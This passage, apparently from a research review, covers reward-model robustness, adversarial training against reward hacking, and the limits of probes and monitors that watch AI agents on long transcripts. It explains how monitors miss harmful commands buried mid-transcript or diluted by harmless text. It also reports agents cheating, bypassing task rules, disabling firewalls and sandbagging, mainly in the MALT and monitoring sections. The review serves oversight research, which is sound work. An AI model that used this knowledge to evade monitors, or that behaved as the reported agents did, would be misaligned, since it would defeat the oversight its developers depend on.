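| | Augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 18.2 |
| | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 |

The penalty gives the smallest drop in accuracy from clean to altered text in every part, but a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a better model, since random guessing would score 50% on both and have no drop. On Chat Hard, the penalty almost halves the drop, but more than half of that reduction comes from a 4.2-point fall in clean accuracy, while accuracy on altered text rises by 3.6 points. On Safety, the penalty makes the model less accurate than the standard model on both kinds of text, and the drop shrinks only because clean accuracy falls further.

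*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a case.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that a model trained only to answer paraphrased questions consistently learned to say "Yes" to every question about the medical images. Its answers hardly varied with the wording, but its accuracy fell to chance. Adding a loss for wrong answers prevented this.

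Whether a developer should accept the trade depends on what share of inputs in use are altered. If the penalty lowers accuracy by L points on clean text and raises it by G points on altered text, it improves overall accuracy when that share exceeds L/(L + G). The share would have to exceed 35% on Reasoning, 42% on Chat and 54% on Chat Hard. On Safety, the penalty would not improve overall accuracy at any share.

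These figures hold only if the alterations in use resemble the mixture in the test, which includes misleading code comments and prompts in a letter-shifting cipher. Few developers will encounter those as often as they appear in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on altered text is still the better guide to real quality, because models may have overfitted to the clean benchmark. The maths boxes support this argument, but a developer with real inputs can measure accuracy on both clean and altered text directly.

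The paper suggests that Safety did worse because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples. But HelpSteer2 has no dedicated code or maths examples either, and Reasoning still improved on altered text, so this explanation is incomplete.

### Protection against changes absent from training

The penalty also helped with changes that were not used in training. Excluding paraphrases, the average drop in accuracy on altered text shrank from 15.9 to 8.3 points on Chat, from 17.1 to 8.9 on Chat Hard, from 9.1 to 5.8 on Safety and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning. Part of this improvement reflects lower accuracy on the original text. On Safety, accuracy on altered text also fell, but it rose on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning.

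One change, called Ignore Above, puts the better response before the prompt with an instruction to disregard that response. Although this differs greatly from a paraphrase, the drop it caused shrank as the researchers increased α.

The results for paraphrases themselves were less consistent. The penalty reduced the drop from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on Chat Hard, and the drop on Reasoning rose from 4.9 to 5.5. Better handling of paraphrases therefore can't fully explain the wider protection. Perhaps the penalty makes scores less sensitive to the input in general, much as small random noise does in Bishop's analysis. That would explain both the protection against unfamiliar changes and the lower accuracy on clean text.

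### Effects on the models that use the rewards

Wu and colleagues had a language model write 64 responses to each prompt, then used either the standard reward model or the one with the penalty to pick the best. They also fine-tuned the language model on responses picked this way. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the reward model with the penalty led to better outputs than the standard one in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons.

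AI judges often favour longer answers, so the researchers repeated the comparison with answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The penalty model won 58% and 57% of these comparisons when it picked from 64 responses, and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. The judge also wrote the training paraphrases, so the reward model may have picked up some of the judge's preferences.

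### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

Unlike paraphrasing, adversarial training targets a particular reward model's weaknesses. Developers look for responses that the model scores wrongly and add them to the training data with the right label.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model, the adversary, to find such responses. The method needs the target reward model r₁ and a second reward model r₂. When the target's score exceeds T(x), the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the adversary receives

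r₁(x, y) − λr₂(x, y).

Otherwise it receives r₁(x, y) minus a constant large enough to make this outcome worse. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. Both reward models' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 10, a response that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model receives 21, while one that scores 3 and 1 receives −7. The adversary therefore learns to write responses that get high scores from the target and very low scores from the second model.

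Bukharin and colleagues keep only responses for which the models' scores differ by an unusually large amount. Each is the rejected response in a new training pair, and the preferred response is an ordinary one with an above-average score. They add about 1,000 pairs, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack the new model. The attack stops working after two rounds.

The adversary found different weaknesses in different models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long answer, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to text without punctuation. According to human judges, the attacks succeeded in 100% of cases against Skywork, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron and 79% against Nemotron-4. TextFooler, an older method that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded in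 13% to 20%. When the judges did not count an attack as a success, the response may not have been bad, in which case automatically labeling it "rejected" would be wrong.

Adversarial training raised the reward model's RewardBench score slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0. It helped more when researchers used the reward model to train a language model. With an ordinary reward model, the language model eventually learns to raise its score without giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. With the adversarially trained one, quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In a simulated setting where the researchers could measure true quality, the best result was only a little better than with other methods, so the main benefit was that adversarial training delayed reward hacking.

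About 1,000 adversarial pairs worked best. Using more made the trained language model worse, probably because the adversarial responses resembled one another. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, without training an adversary. To find good responses with unfairly low scores, they generate text with a language model that already writes good responses, and at each step favour those of its most likely next tokens that lower the reward. To find bad responses with high scores, they use a model trained on reversed preferences and favour tokens that raise the reward. They apply the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fits best, and add the failures to the original data.

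This enlarged the training set by about 10%. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy under padding, repetition and misspelling, though they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on clean text fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to three and nine pairs. The robustness results are percentage drops in accuracy, so they have the same weakness as the drops in *reWordBench*.

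Other researchers search for a reward model's failures but do not retrain it on them. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's activations. The detector then reduces the reward for suspicious responses. A detector trained on one kind of exploit also helped to suppress other kinds.

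*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) applies the idea to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for marking an answer. Before a model trains on a task, an adversary tries to score well on the rubric without answering properly. The system then revises the rubric until an honest answer scores higher than the adversary's, with a limit of two revisions. This improved results on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, for models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. The adversary succeeded mostly because rubrics were loosely worded or had no penalty for false statements.

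### Random edits compared with searched-for failures

Bukharin and colleagues compared their method, which trains on adversarial examples, with RRM, which adds randomly chosen responses written for other prompts as extra training examples. RRM did well, but training with the adversarial examples stayed stable for longer. Pathmanathan and Huang found that random changes could produce bad responses with high scores but rarely good responses with low scores, while their guided search found both.

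Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made a more direct comparison. They trained versions of the same 3-billion-parameter reward model on the same preference data with different extra losses. One version trained on simple character and word edits, such as swaps and deletions. Another trained on word replacements that the model's own gradients suggested would raise the score. A third trained on responses with an unrelated sentence inserted. For an edited response y′, all three add a loss proportional to

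max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))².

This loss is zero unless the edit raises the score. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, it lets the model score damaged text lower, which is often correct. A fourth version used the paraphrase penalty, and a fifth combined the first three methods with small changes to the numbers that represent each word.

The researchers then attacked 300 rejected responses. The attack ran for up to 512 steps, and at each step it tried 256 edited versions and kept the highest-scoring ones. It succeeded if the rejected response ended up scoring higher than the preferred one. The researchers also inserted unrelated sentences into good responses and counted how often the score rose. In the table, lower is better except in the last column.

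| Extra training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrase penalty | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
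| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

Training on gradient-guided swaps protected against simple edits almost as well as training on simple edits did, but the reverse wasn't true. When the extra losses were weighted much more heavily, simple edits succeeded about 30% of the time against both versions. Gradient-guided attacks succeeded 42% of the time against the version trained on gradient-guided swaps and 70% against the version trained on simple edits. Training on simple edits is still useful because it substantially reduces successful attacks and needs no gradient search. No training method in the table gave much protection against plausible word swaps, which leave the text readable.

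The paraphrase penalty hardly helped, which seems to conflict with *reWordBench*. But *reWordBench* makes the same changes for every model, whereas these attacks target the weaknesses of a specific model. Wu and colleagues had expected such attacks to do more damage. The penalty weights also differed. Tamber and colleagues used about 0.001, having chosen settings that kept the loss on clean data low, while Wu and colleagues used 10. The weights aren't directly comparable because the main losses and score scales differ, but a heavier penalty might have given more protection and reduced clean accuracy further.

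Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter language models with rewards from the ordinary and combined reward models. In comparisons by an AI judge, the language models trained with the combined version won about 46% of the time and lost 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. They also stayed closer to the original language model during training, which is consistent with less reward hacking. At this size, the combined reward model was also slightly more accurate on clean text (67.8% compared with 66.9%).

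A weak test can make adversarial training look much more effective than it is. Tamber and colleagues show this with a search-engine model trained against simple edits. Training cut a short attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. When they allowed the attack four times as many steps and more candidates per step, the same training cut its success rate only from almost 100% to 78%.

### Newer reward models

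More training data hasn't removed these weaknesses. Tamber and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, without adversarial training. Simple-edit attacks succeeded against 86% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% for the 3-billion one and 84% for the 8-billion one. The 57% rate is slightly lower than the rate their own combined training achieved at the same size, so a large amount of ordinary data can help, but the attacks succeeded almost as often against the largest model as against the smallest.

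*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also tests two Skywork-Reward-V2 models and uses gradients to search for paraphrases that make them reverse a correct preference. *Reward Auditor* (2025) covers more ordinary faults, including several close to those in *reWordBench*, such as extra spaces around punctuation and a meaningless username after the instruction.

The clearest recent evidence on paraphrases comes from robotics. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5, showing each model the same recording with different wordings of the goal. One wording, for example, listed picking up a radish and putting it in a pink bowl as two steps in order, while another put the first step in a subordinate clause. They counted a contradiction when one wording led to a score of 1 or 2 and another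 to a score of 4 or 5. With the most heavily reworded goals, GPT-5.1 contradicted itself on 30% of recordings and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61%. Larger models were usually less consistent than smaller ones in the same family.

Jeung and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases. On the same heavily reworded goals, contradictions fell from 20% to 6% of recordings, and accuracy also improved, with the average error falling from 1.02 to 0.37 points. But the comparison was with a general-purpose model, so much of the gain may come from ordinary training on progress labels rather than the penalty. RoboReward-4B, an existing reward model for robots, already had contradictions in 9% of recordings and an average error of 0.46 points.

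A more consistent model can still be less accurate. When the paraphrases changed only individual words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 contradicted itself on 5% of recordings and Gemini 3 Flash on 27%, yet Claude's average error was larger, at 1.00 compared with 0.68. Consistency did help with choosing between recordings. On the most heavily reworded goals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same average error, but Claude was much more consistent. When each picked the best of 20 recordings, Claude's choice was 0.58 points below the best available and Flash-Lite's was 1.33 points below.

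## Do oversight models need full-length transcripts in training?

Oversight models don't always need full-length transcripts in training. Probes that search for the most suspicious short passage can classify prompts of nearly a million tokens after training only on short ones. Developers still need long examples to test these probes, because a probe has many more chances to raise a false alarm on a long harmless input. The evidence is weaker for monitors that read text. When researchers fine-tuned one on longer transcripts, it improved on cases almost identical to its training examples but showed no clear gain on others.

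In nearly all of these experiments, the harmful part is a brief passage in a long harmless input, like the single command in the firewall session. Misbehaviour that becomes clear only from several actions that are far apart is harder to catch, and nobody has shown that training on longer examples solves this problem.

### Why averaging hides a short attack

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are users' requests rather than records of an agent's actions, but in both cases a few sentences matter and the rest of the input can be very long.

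The standard training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns of conversation. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on a separate validation set of short prompts. For the test set, they added long prompts made by joining a request to whole code repositories. Harmful requests came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

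A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe should do better, because it learns which tokens deserve more weight. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a vector yⱼ for token j. It then computes

Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ),

where the learned vector v measures how harmful a token looks and the learned vector q sets its weight. The full probe adds up several of these averages, called heads, each with its own q and v.

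The attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks but 87.9% of long ones. The formula explains the difference, because it divides each token's weight by the total weight of all tokens in the prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, and each gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request has 98% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 6% in a prompt of 900,000. The probe may recognise the request equally well in both cases, but its final score is far lower in the long prompt.

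The same effect appears in much shorter texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of combining token scores to detect false statements in a model's answers. On Mistral-Nemo, taking the highest score instead of the average raised AUROC by 8.1 points with answers limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points with a limit of 1,024.

### Adding long prompts to the training data

Training the attention probe on long prompts as well almost removed the problem. The probe then missed 1.3% of long attacks, and the share of harmless long prompts it flagged rose from zero to 1.2%. An attention probe can therefore handle long inputs if it learns in training how much to reduce the weight on ordinary tokens.

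This training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts alone. A probe needs the watched model's activations for every token. If the model produces 5,000 numbers per token and each takes two bytes, the activations for a single million-token prompt take up 10 gigabytes of memory. The long examples did not all fit in the processors' memory, so Kramár and colleagues built software to move the data in and out during training. The figure of 22 is for their system, and another developer's could be higher or lower.

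A 22-fold increase may be acceptable for one final probe, since probes are small and take little compute to train. It matters more while a developer is comparing designs. The Gemini team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation set, and an automated search tried about 2,500 further designs. Collecting and labelling realistic long transcripts would be a separate expense.

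### Taking the maximum instead of the average

Kramár and colleagues also changed how the probe combines its token scores. Their MultiMax design replaces each head's average with a maximum:

Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ).

Each head contributes the score of its most suspicious token. Adding harmless text can't lower that maximum, so a long prompt no longer dilutes an attack's effect on the score.

However, harmless text can also raise the maximum. Suppose each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring high enough to trigger a flag. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would then raise a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Real token scores aren't independent, but false alarms can still rise sharply with length. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82.1% of harmless long ones, so its perfect record on long attacks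 is of little use.

A compromise is to average over a short stretch and then take the highest average. The design that the researchers selected for further tests computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens:

max over t of [ Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ ], with j running from t − 9 to t.

Here aⱼ is the attention weight of token j. One odd token is less likely to cause a false alarm because its neighbours moderate the score. Distant text does not affect the window's score. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

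The running average that Cunningham and colleagues used for the same purpose did worse in this setting. It missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. Its scores come from a simple linear probe, whereas the new designs first pass the activations through a small network.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Reworded attacks missed | Overall error |
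|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, short training | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, long training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Design from automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
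| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error is a weighted average of nine error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50 because attacks are rare, and false alarms on harmless security questions have a weight of 2. The paper gives the weight for missed attacks as 5, but its published totals match a weight of 2. With a weight of 2, missing 87.9% of long attacks adds only about 1.5 points to the attention probe's overall error. A developer who saw only the 3.53% total would have little reason to suspect that the probe was almost useless on long inputs.

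The discrepancy in the weights doesn't change the comparison between longer training data and a better design. With a weight of 5, the same error rates give a weighted error of about 3.9% for the attention probe with long training and 3.6% to 4.2% for the three best redesigned probes. The gaps on long attacks are also small. Judging by the published rates, the test set has about 230 long attacks, so miss rates of 1.3% and 3.0% differ by only about four prompts.

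The design with an error of 2.53% came from AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Early in the search, AlphaEvolve came up with using the maximum on its own. The final probe was trained only on short prompts and a few multi-turn attacks, but the search had used some long examples to compare designs. Long data therefore influenced the choice of design, though not the probe's weights directly.

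Taking a maximum isn't always better. On public datasets where the training and test inputs came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.970 to 0.979 for the researchers' own maximum and window designs. Averaging uses evidence from the whole text, which helps when texts are short or when the relevant quality, such as the topic of a news article, is present throughout the text.

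### Errors that neither remedy removed

Long training data and new designs only partly helped with two other shifts. The multi-turn attacks began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious only later. The attention probe missed 35.9% of them when trained on short data and 29.3% when trained on long data, and the three redesigned probes in the table missed between 20.9% and 32.1%. The training set had only 41 such attacks, so this result is weak evidence of what more examples might achieve.

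In the other test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded short attacks as part of a longer narrative. The researchers counted only reworded prompts that still produced a harmful answer. Training on long inputs left 35.5% of these attacks undetected, and the ten-token windows left 42.5%. Because these prompts are short, a remedy for length was unlikely to help much. Attacks that used existing techniques for evading safety training were easier to detect, but the automated design still missed 11.3% of them.

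Prompted language models handled both shifts better, which is one reason to combine them with a probe. In a cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to a language model. The lowest error came from sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

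A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe confidently clears. If a diluted score falls below τ₁, the language model never receives the prompt. The probe's handling of long inputs therefore still matters when a better classifier follows it.

### Monitors on long coding transcripts

Monitors that read text also become less reliable as inputs grow. *Classifier Context Rot* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on transcripts in which an agent disables a firewall. The models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work than in the original transcripts. With a 30-fold increase, a monitor that misses 2% of harmful actions in short transcripts would miss 60% in long ones.

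Martin and Roger also took ordinary coding sessions and inserted single commands that plainly stole data or ran a script from an outside address. These commands are easy to detect in short transcripts, but none of the three models caught them all in long ones. Detection was worst when the command was in the middle of the transcript. When the researchers put 500,000 harmless tokens before each firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning detected only 5% of the attacks. The detection rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less. More reasoning usually helped, but it did not improve GPT-5.4's detection on the firewall transcripts with text added at the start.

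The monitors answered only "true" or "false", and the study did not measure their false alarm rates precisely. It therefore can't show how much of the loss a lower threshold would recover.

Two changes to how the monitor reads the transcript improved detection without any training. One was to insert a reminder after every tool call to look for malicious actions. This helped with the obvious commands, but not with the subtler firewall attacks when they had 300,000 tokens of other work on each side. The other was to run the monitor several times during the session, each time on everything up to that point. More frequent checks caught more attacks because one was likely to come soon after the harmful action.

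Rereading the transcript at every check multiplies the amount of text an oversight model has to process. Suppose a session has 500,000 tokens spread evenly over 1,000 actions. Rereading everything so far after each action means processing about 250 million tokens, while doing so after every hundredth action means processing 2.75 million. Storing earlier computations can reduce the computation needed. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. If ten checks each had an independent 1% chance of one, 9.6% of harmless sessions would be flagged at least once.

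Martin and Roger then tried training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on monitoring tasks of 65,000 tokens, using two datasets.

- The first dataset had genuine transcripts with synthetic one-line attacks inserted. The model improved a great deal on the very similar test with inserted commands. On firewall transcripts with added text at the start, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.
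- The second dataset had artificial logs, such as records of company spending, and a policy on which purchases needed approval. It led to small gains on the inserted commands and worse results on the firewall transcripts. Making the logs more varied did not help.

The large gain on near-identical cases shows that training can improve the model's ability to find a line in a long text. But the model may have learned mainly to notice commands that look out of place, which helps little when a harmful action fits the surrounding work. The trial also doesn't settle whether full-length training works, since 65,000 tokens is less than a tenth of the length of the longest test inputs. And because the training attacks were synthetic, even a better result would not have shown how well the monitor performs on real misbehaviour.

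### Does length harm every monitor?

Length affects some monitors much more than others, so one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's. In the Gemini study, Flash-Lite, the smallest of three prompted models, missed 11.4% of short attacks and 55.4% of long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% and 6.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and 13.4%. The short and long sets contain different attacks, which may explain the two larger models' slight improvements but is much less likely to explain Flash-Lite's 44-point increase.

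*The Oversight Gap* similarly found that two of seven monitors became much less accurate on long sessions. The monitors judged whether an online service had leaked one customer's data to another, given two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points of accuracy, while the other five stayed level or gained up to 9. The average across all seven declined smoothly, a pattern that no individual monitor followed. Results on short sessions did not predict which monitors would fail.

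In another condition of the same experiment, the monitors received only one of the two runs, which by design contained no evidence of a leak. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. A developer who tested only long transcripts might blame the length for these poor results, even though the monitor would have done just as badly on a short version.

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether length shifts suspicion scores or erases the difference in scores between transcripts with and without a violation. It compared pairs of transcripts that differed only in whether they contained a violation. In each transcript, an agent read a user's emails and paid the user's debts to friends. The violations included paying a misspelt address, paying the wrong person and splitting a forbidden payment into smaller ones. The researchers lengthened the transcripts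 with irrelevant email and file searches, and monitors rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between the average suspicion scores for bad and harmless runs shrank to almost zero above 50,000 tokens. Harmless runs sometimes scored higher than bad ones, which a new threshold can't fix. The inputs were only about a tenth as long as many coding transcripts, so a monitor can start losing its ability to tell bad runs from harmless ones well before that length when the task requires it to remember and compare details.

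Yang and colleagues then split the work into two stages. One model read the whole transcript and listed the relevant facts, and another judged only that list. For most kinds of violation, this restored a gap of more than 1.5 points on transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. All seven Claude models tested improved at detecting payments that broke an explicit restriction, but the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex cases.

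Part of the improvement probably came from better instructions. The prompt for the fact-finding stage was specific to each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor was only asked to look for suspicious behaviour in general. *The Oversight Gap* reports that in one test on short exchanges, telling monitors exactly what to check removed 61% of the gap between their accuracy and the best possible. A fairer comparison would give both of Yang and colleagues' monitors the same list of violations. A developer who can't list the likely violations in advance should expect a smaller gain from the two-stage method.

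### When the transcript doesn't fit

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. If a transcript is longer, the model either gives no score or judges a shortened version. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this limit affects a reward model that judges coding agents.

Their reward model takes the full transcript and final code change as input and predicts YES or NO for whether the agent solved the task. The score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), where the terms are the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. They trained it on about 100,000 transcripts, labelled by running software tests on the result. For evaluation, an agent made 32 attempts at each of 500 programming tasks, and they used the reward model to select the highest-scoring attempt at each task.

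| Context window (tokens) | Transcripts that fit | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

The results appear to be for the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. With a window of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, using the reward model to choose an attempt was therefore about as good as choosing one at random. The model could score so few attempts that it had little to choose from.

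The longest transcripts had a disproportionate effect on accuracy. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens let the model score another 76% of transcripts and increased accuracy by 3.2 points. The next doubling added only 11% more transcripts but another 2.4 points. Shum and colleagues note that difficult tasks, where picking the right attempt matters most, typically produce very long transcripts. The final increase added 1.4 points, which is seven tasks out of 500 and could partly be chance.

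These figures probably show the effect of a larger window in use, rather than the effect of longer training data. The paper gives 256,000 tokens as the window used in training and describes no separate training run for each smaller window. It attributes the improvement to use, because correct but long attempts get no score with a small window and drop out of the selection. The comparison most likely applied different limits to a model that had trained with the largest window. A direct test would train one model on short transcripts and another on transcripts of all lengths, then give both the full window in use.

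Such a test would have to separate length from difficulty. If training transcripts resemble those in the evaluation, a limit of 32,000 tokens would discard seven-eighths of them, and most of the rest would come from easy tasks. The resulting model might do badly on long transcripts because it was trained on few hard problems, even if it could process long text well.

Shum and colleagues estimate that using the longer window takes about twice the graphics memory of a 32,000-token window, which is a moderate increase. Training on 100,000 examples took around 20 hours on four machines with H100 processors.

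### Should the training transcripts come from the same agent?

A developer might also try to train an oversight model on transcripts from the agent it will oversee. Shum and colleagues tested this with two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. For each agent, they compared reward models trained on that agent's transcripts, on transcripts from Claude Sonnet 4, or on both. The calibration error in the table is the average difference between the reward model's score and the actual success rate, so lower is better.

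| Agent | Training transcripts | AUROC | Calibration error | Tasks solved by the chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Same agent | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| | Other model | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| | Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Max | Same agent | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| | Other model | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| | Both | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Using both sources gave the best AUROC for each agent, by about 0.02. For ranking, transcripts from the same agent were barely better than those from Claude, and the differences in tasks solved were at most seven. For Max, the same agent's transcripts gave the best calibration, so an exact match may still be useful where the probabilities themselves matter. Overall, the results favour variety over an exact match.

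Another comparison in the paper shows that a long window doesn't compensate for poorly chosen data. Two reward models had the same 256,000-token window and 20,000 training examples each, and they improved the selection of attempts by almost the same amount (4.7 and 4.5 points). The first had trained on transcripts from several agents and task collections, with two successes for every failure. The second had trained on transcripts from another model and a single task collection, with one success for every four failures. The first model's AUROC was 0.095 higher. In reinforcement learning, an agent trained with the first model improved steadily, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. The two datasets differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible.

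### Choosing between data, design and a longer window

When a transcript doesn't fit in the oversight model's context window, the remedy is a longer window, because training can't help a model judge text it never receives. If a longer window isn't available, the developer can split the transcript, but this may separate an action from the instruction that allowed or forbade it.

When the transcript does fit, the developer can test whether length hurts detection by placing the same short attack in harmless transcripts of increasing length and scoring matching transcripts without the attack. If scores shift by similar amounts with and without the attack, and AUROC doesn't fall, the developer only needs to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. A fall in AUROC means the model has started to miss the evidence among the harmless material.

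If a probe averages its token scores, changing how it combines them is a better first step than training it on long transcripts. In the Gemini study, this change led to nearly the same overall error as training on long data, at a small fraction of the training cost. A developer with a prompted monitor can try specific instructions, reminders, repeated checks or a separate fact-finding stage, and should measure the effect on that model.

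The case for training on long transcripts is strongest when the evidence of misbehaviour is spread out. Suppose an agent makes three payments, 100,000 tokens apart, that each look permitted but together exceed a limit. No window of ten tokens contains all three. The watched model's activations at the last payment may reflect the earlier ones, because the model has read them, but a probe would need examples of this pattern to learn to recognise it. The developer needs transcripts in which the misbehaviour itself extends over many steps, because adding harmless text around a one-line attack doesn't create such examples. The studies of long inputs have so far included few of these transcripts.

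Even a developer who trains only on short inputs needs a fair number of long harmless ones for testing. The Gemini study used 812, which gives a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points at a false alarm rate of 1%. That is precise enough to reject a probe that flags 82% of harmless prompts, but not to reliably distinguish a rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2%.

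## Do monitors trained on synthetic misbehaviour work on real agent transcripts?

Monitors tuned on synthetic misbehaviour can detect induced misbehaviour in working software. In the one direct comparison, they did at least as well as a monitor tuned on transcripts from that software. These monitors are much less reliable on kinds of misbehaviour that their training examples don't cover. Researchers have too few cases of agents misbehaving unprompted to say how well either result applies there.

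### Why developers invent the bad examples

Natural misbehaviour is rare, and someone has to find it among many harmless transcripts. METR collected examples in a dataset called MALT, which has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Its researchers looked for runs with odd scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used a model to help classify transcripts. They found 103 natural runs in which the agent ignored or bypassed the rules of its task, 32 in which it gave up with plenty of resources left, and about 50 examples of milder or stranger behaviour. They also looked for sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately underperforms or sabotages its work, and found no severe natural case.

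These search methods affect which cases end up in the dataset. A keyword search finds agents that write the keyword, and a search for odd scores finds only cheating that changes the score. A monitor trained on such cases would be trained mostly on the misbehaviour that is easiest to find. METR also presumes that 8,229 transcripts it hasn't reviewed are harmless, and expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. That is roughly 490 transcripts, more than the number in which it identified natural misbehaviour.

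Developers therefore produce examples of misbehaviour themselves. They can instruct a model to misbehave in a real software environment, or have a language model write the whole transcript. They often test monitors in the same way. According to GovAI, OpenAI and Anthropic measure theirs with synthetic attacks. A developer could thus train and test a monitor on synthetic misbehaviour and still not know how it handles misbehaviour that occurs naturally.

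### How prompted runs differ from natural ones

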